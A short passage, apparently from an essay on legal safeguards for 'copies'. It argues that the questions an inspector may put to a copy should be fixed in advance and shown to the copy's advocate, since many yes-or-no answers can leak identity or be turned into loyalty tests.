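The protection also depends on who writes the questions. A single yes-or-no answer about torture reveals very little, but thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one individual among a billion. A government could just as easily have the same inspector ask whether a copy is loyal. The law should therefore fix the list of questions in advance and let the copy's advocate see it.
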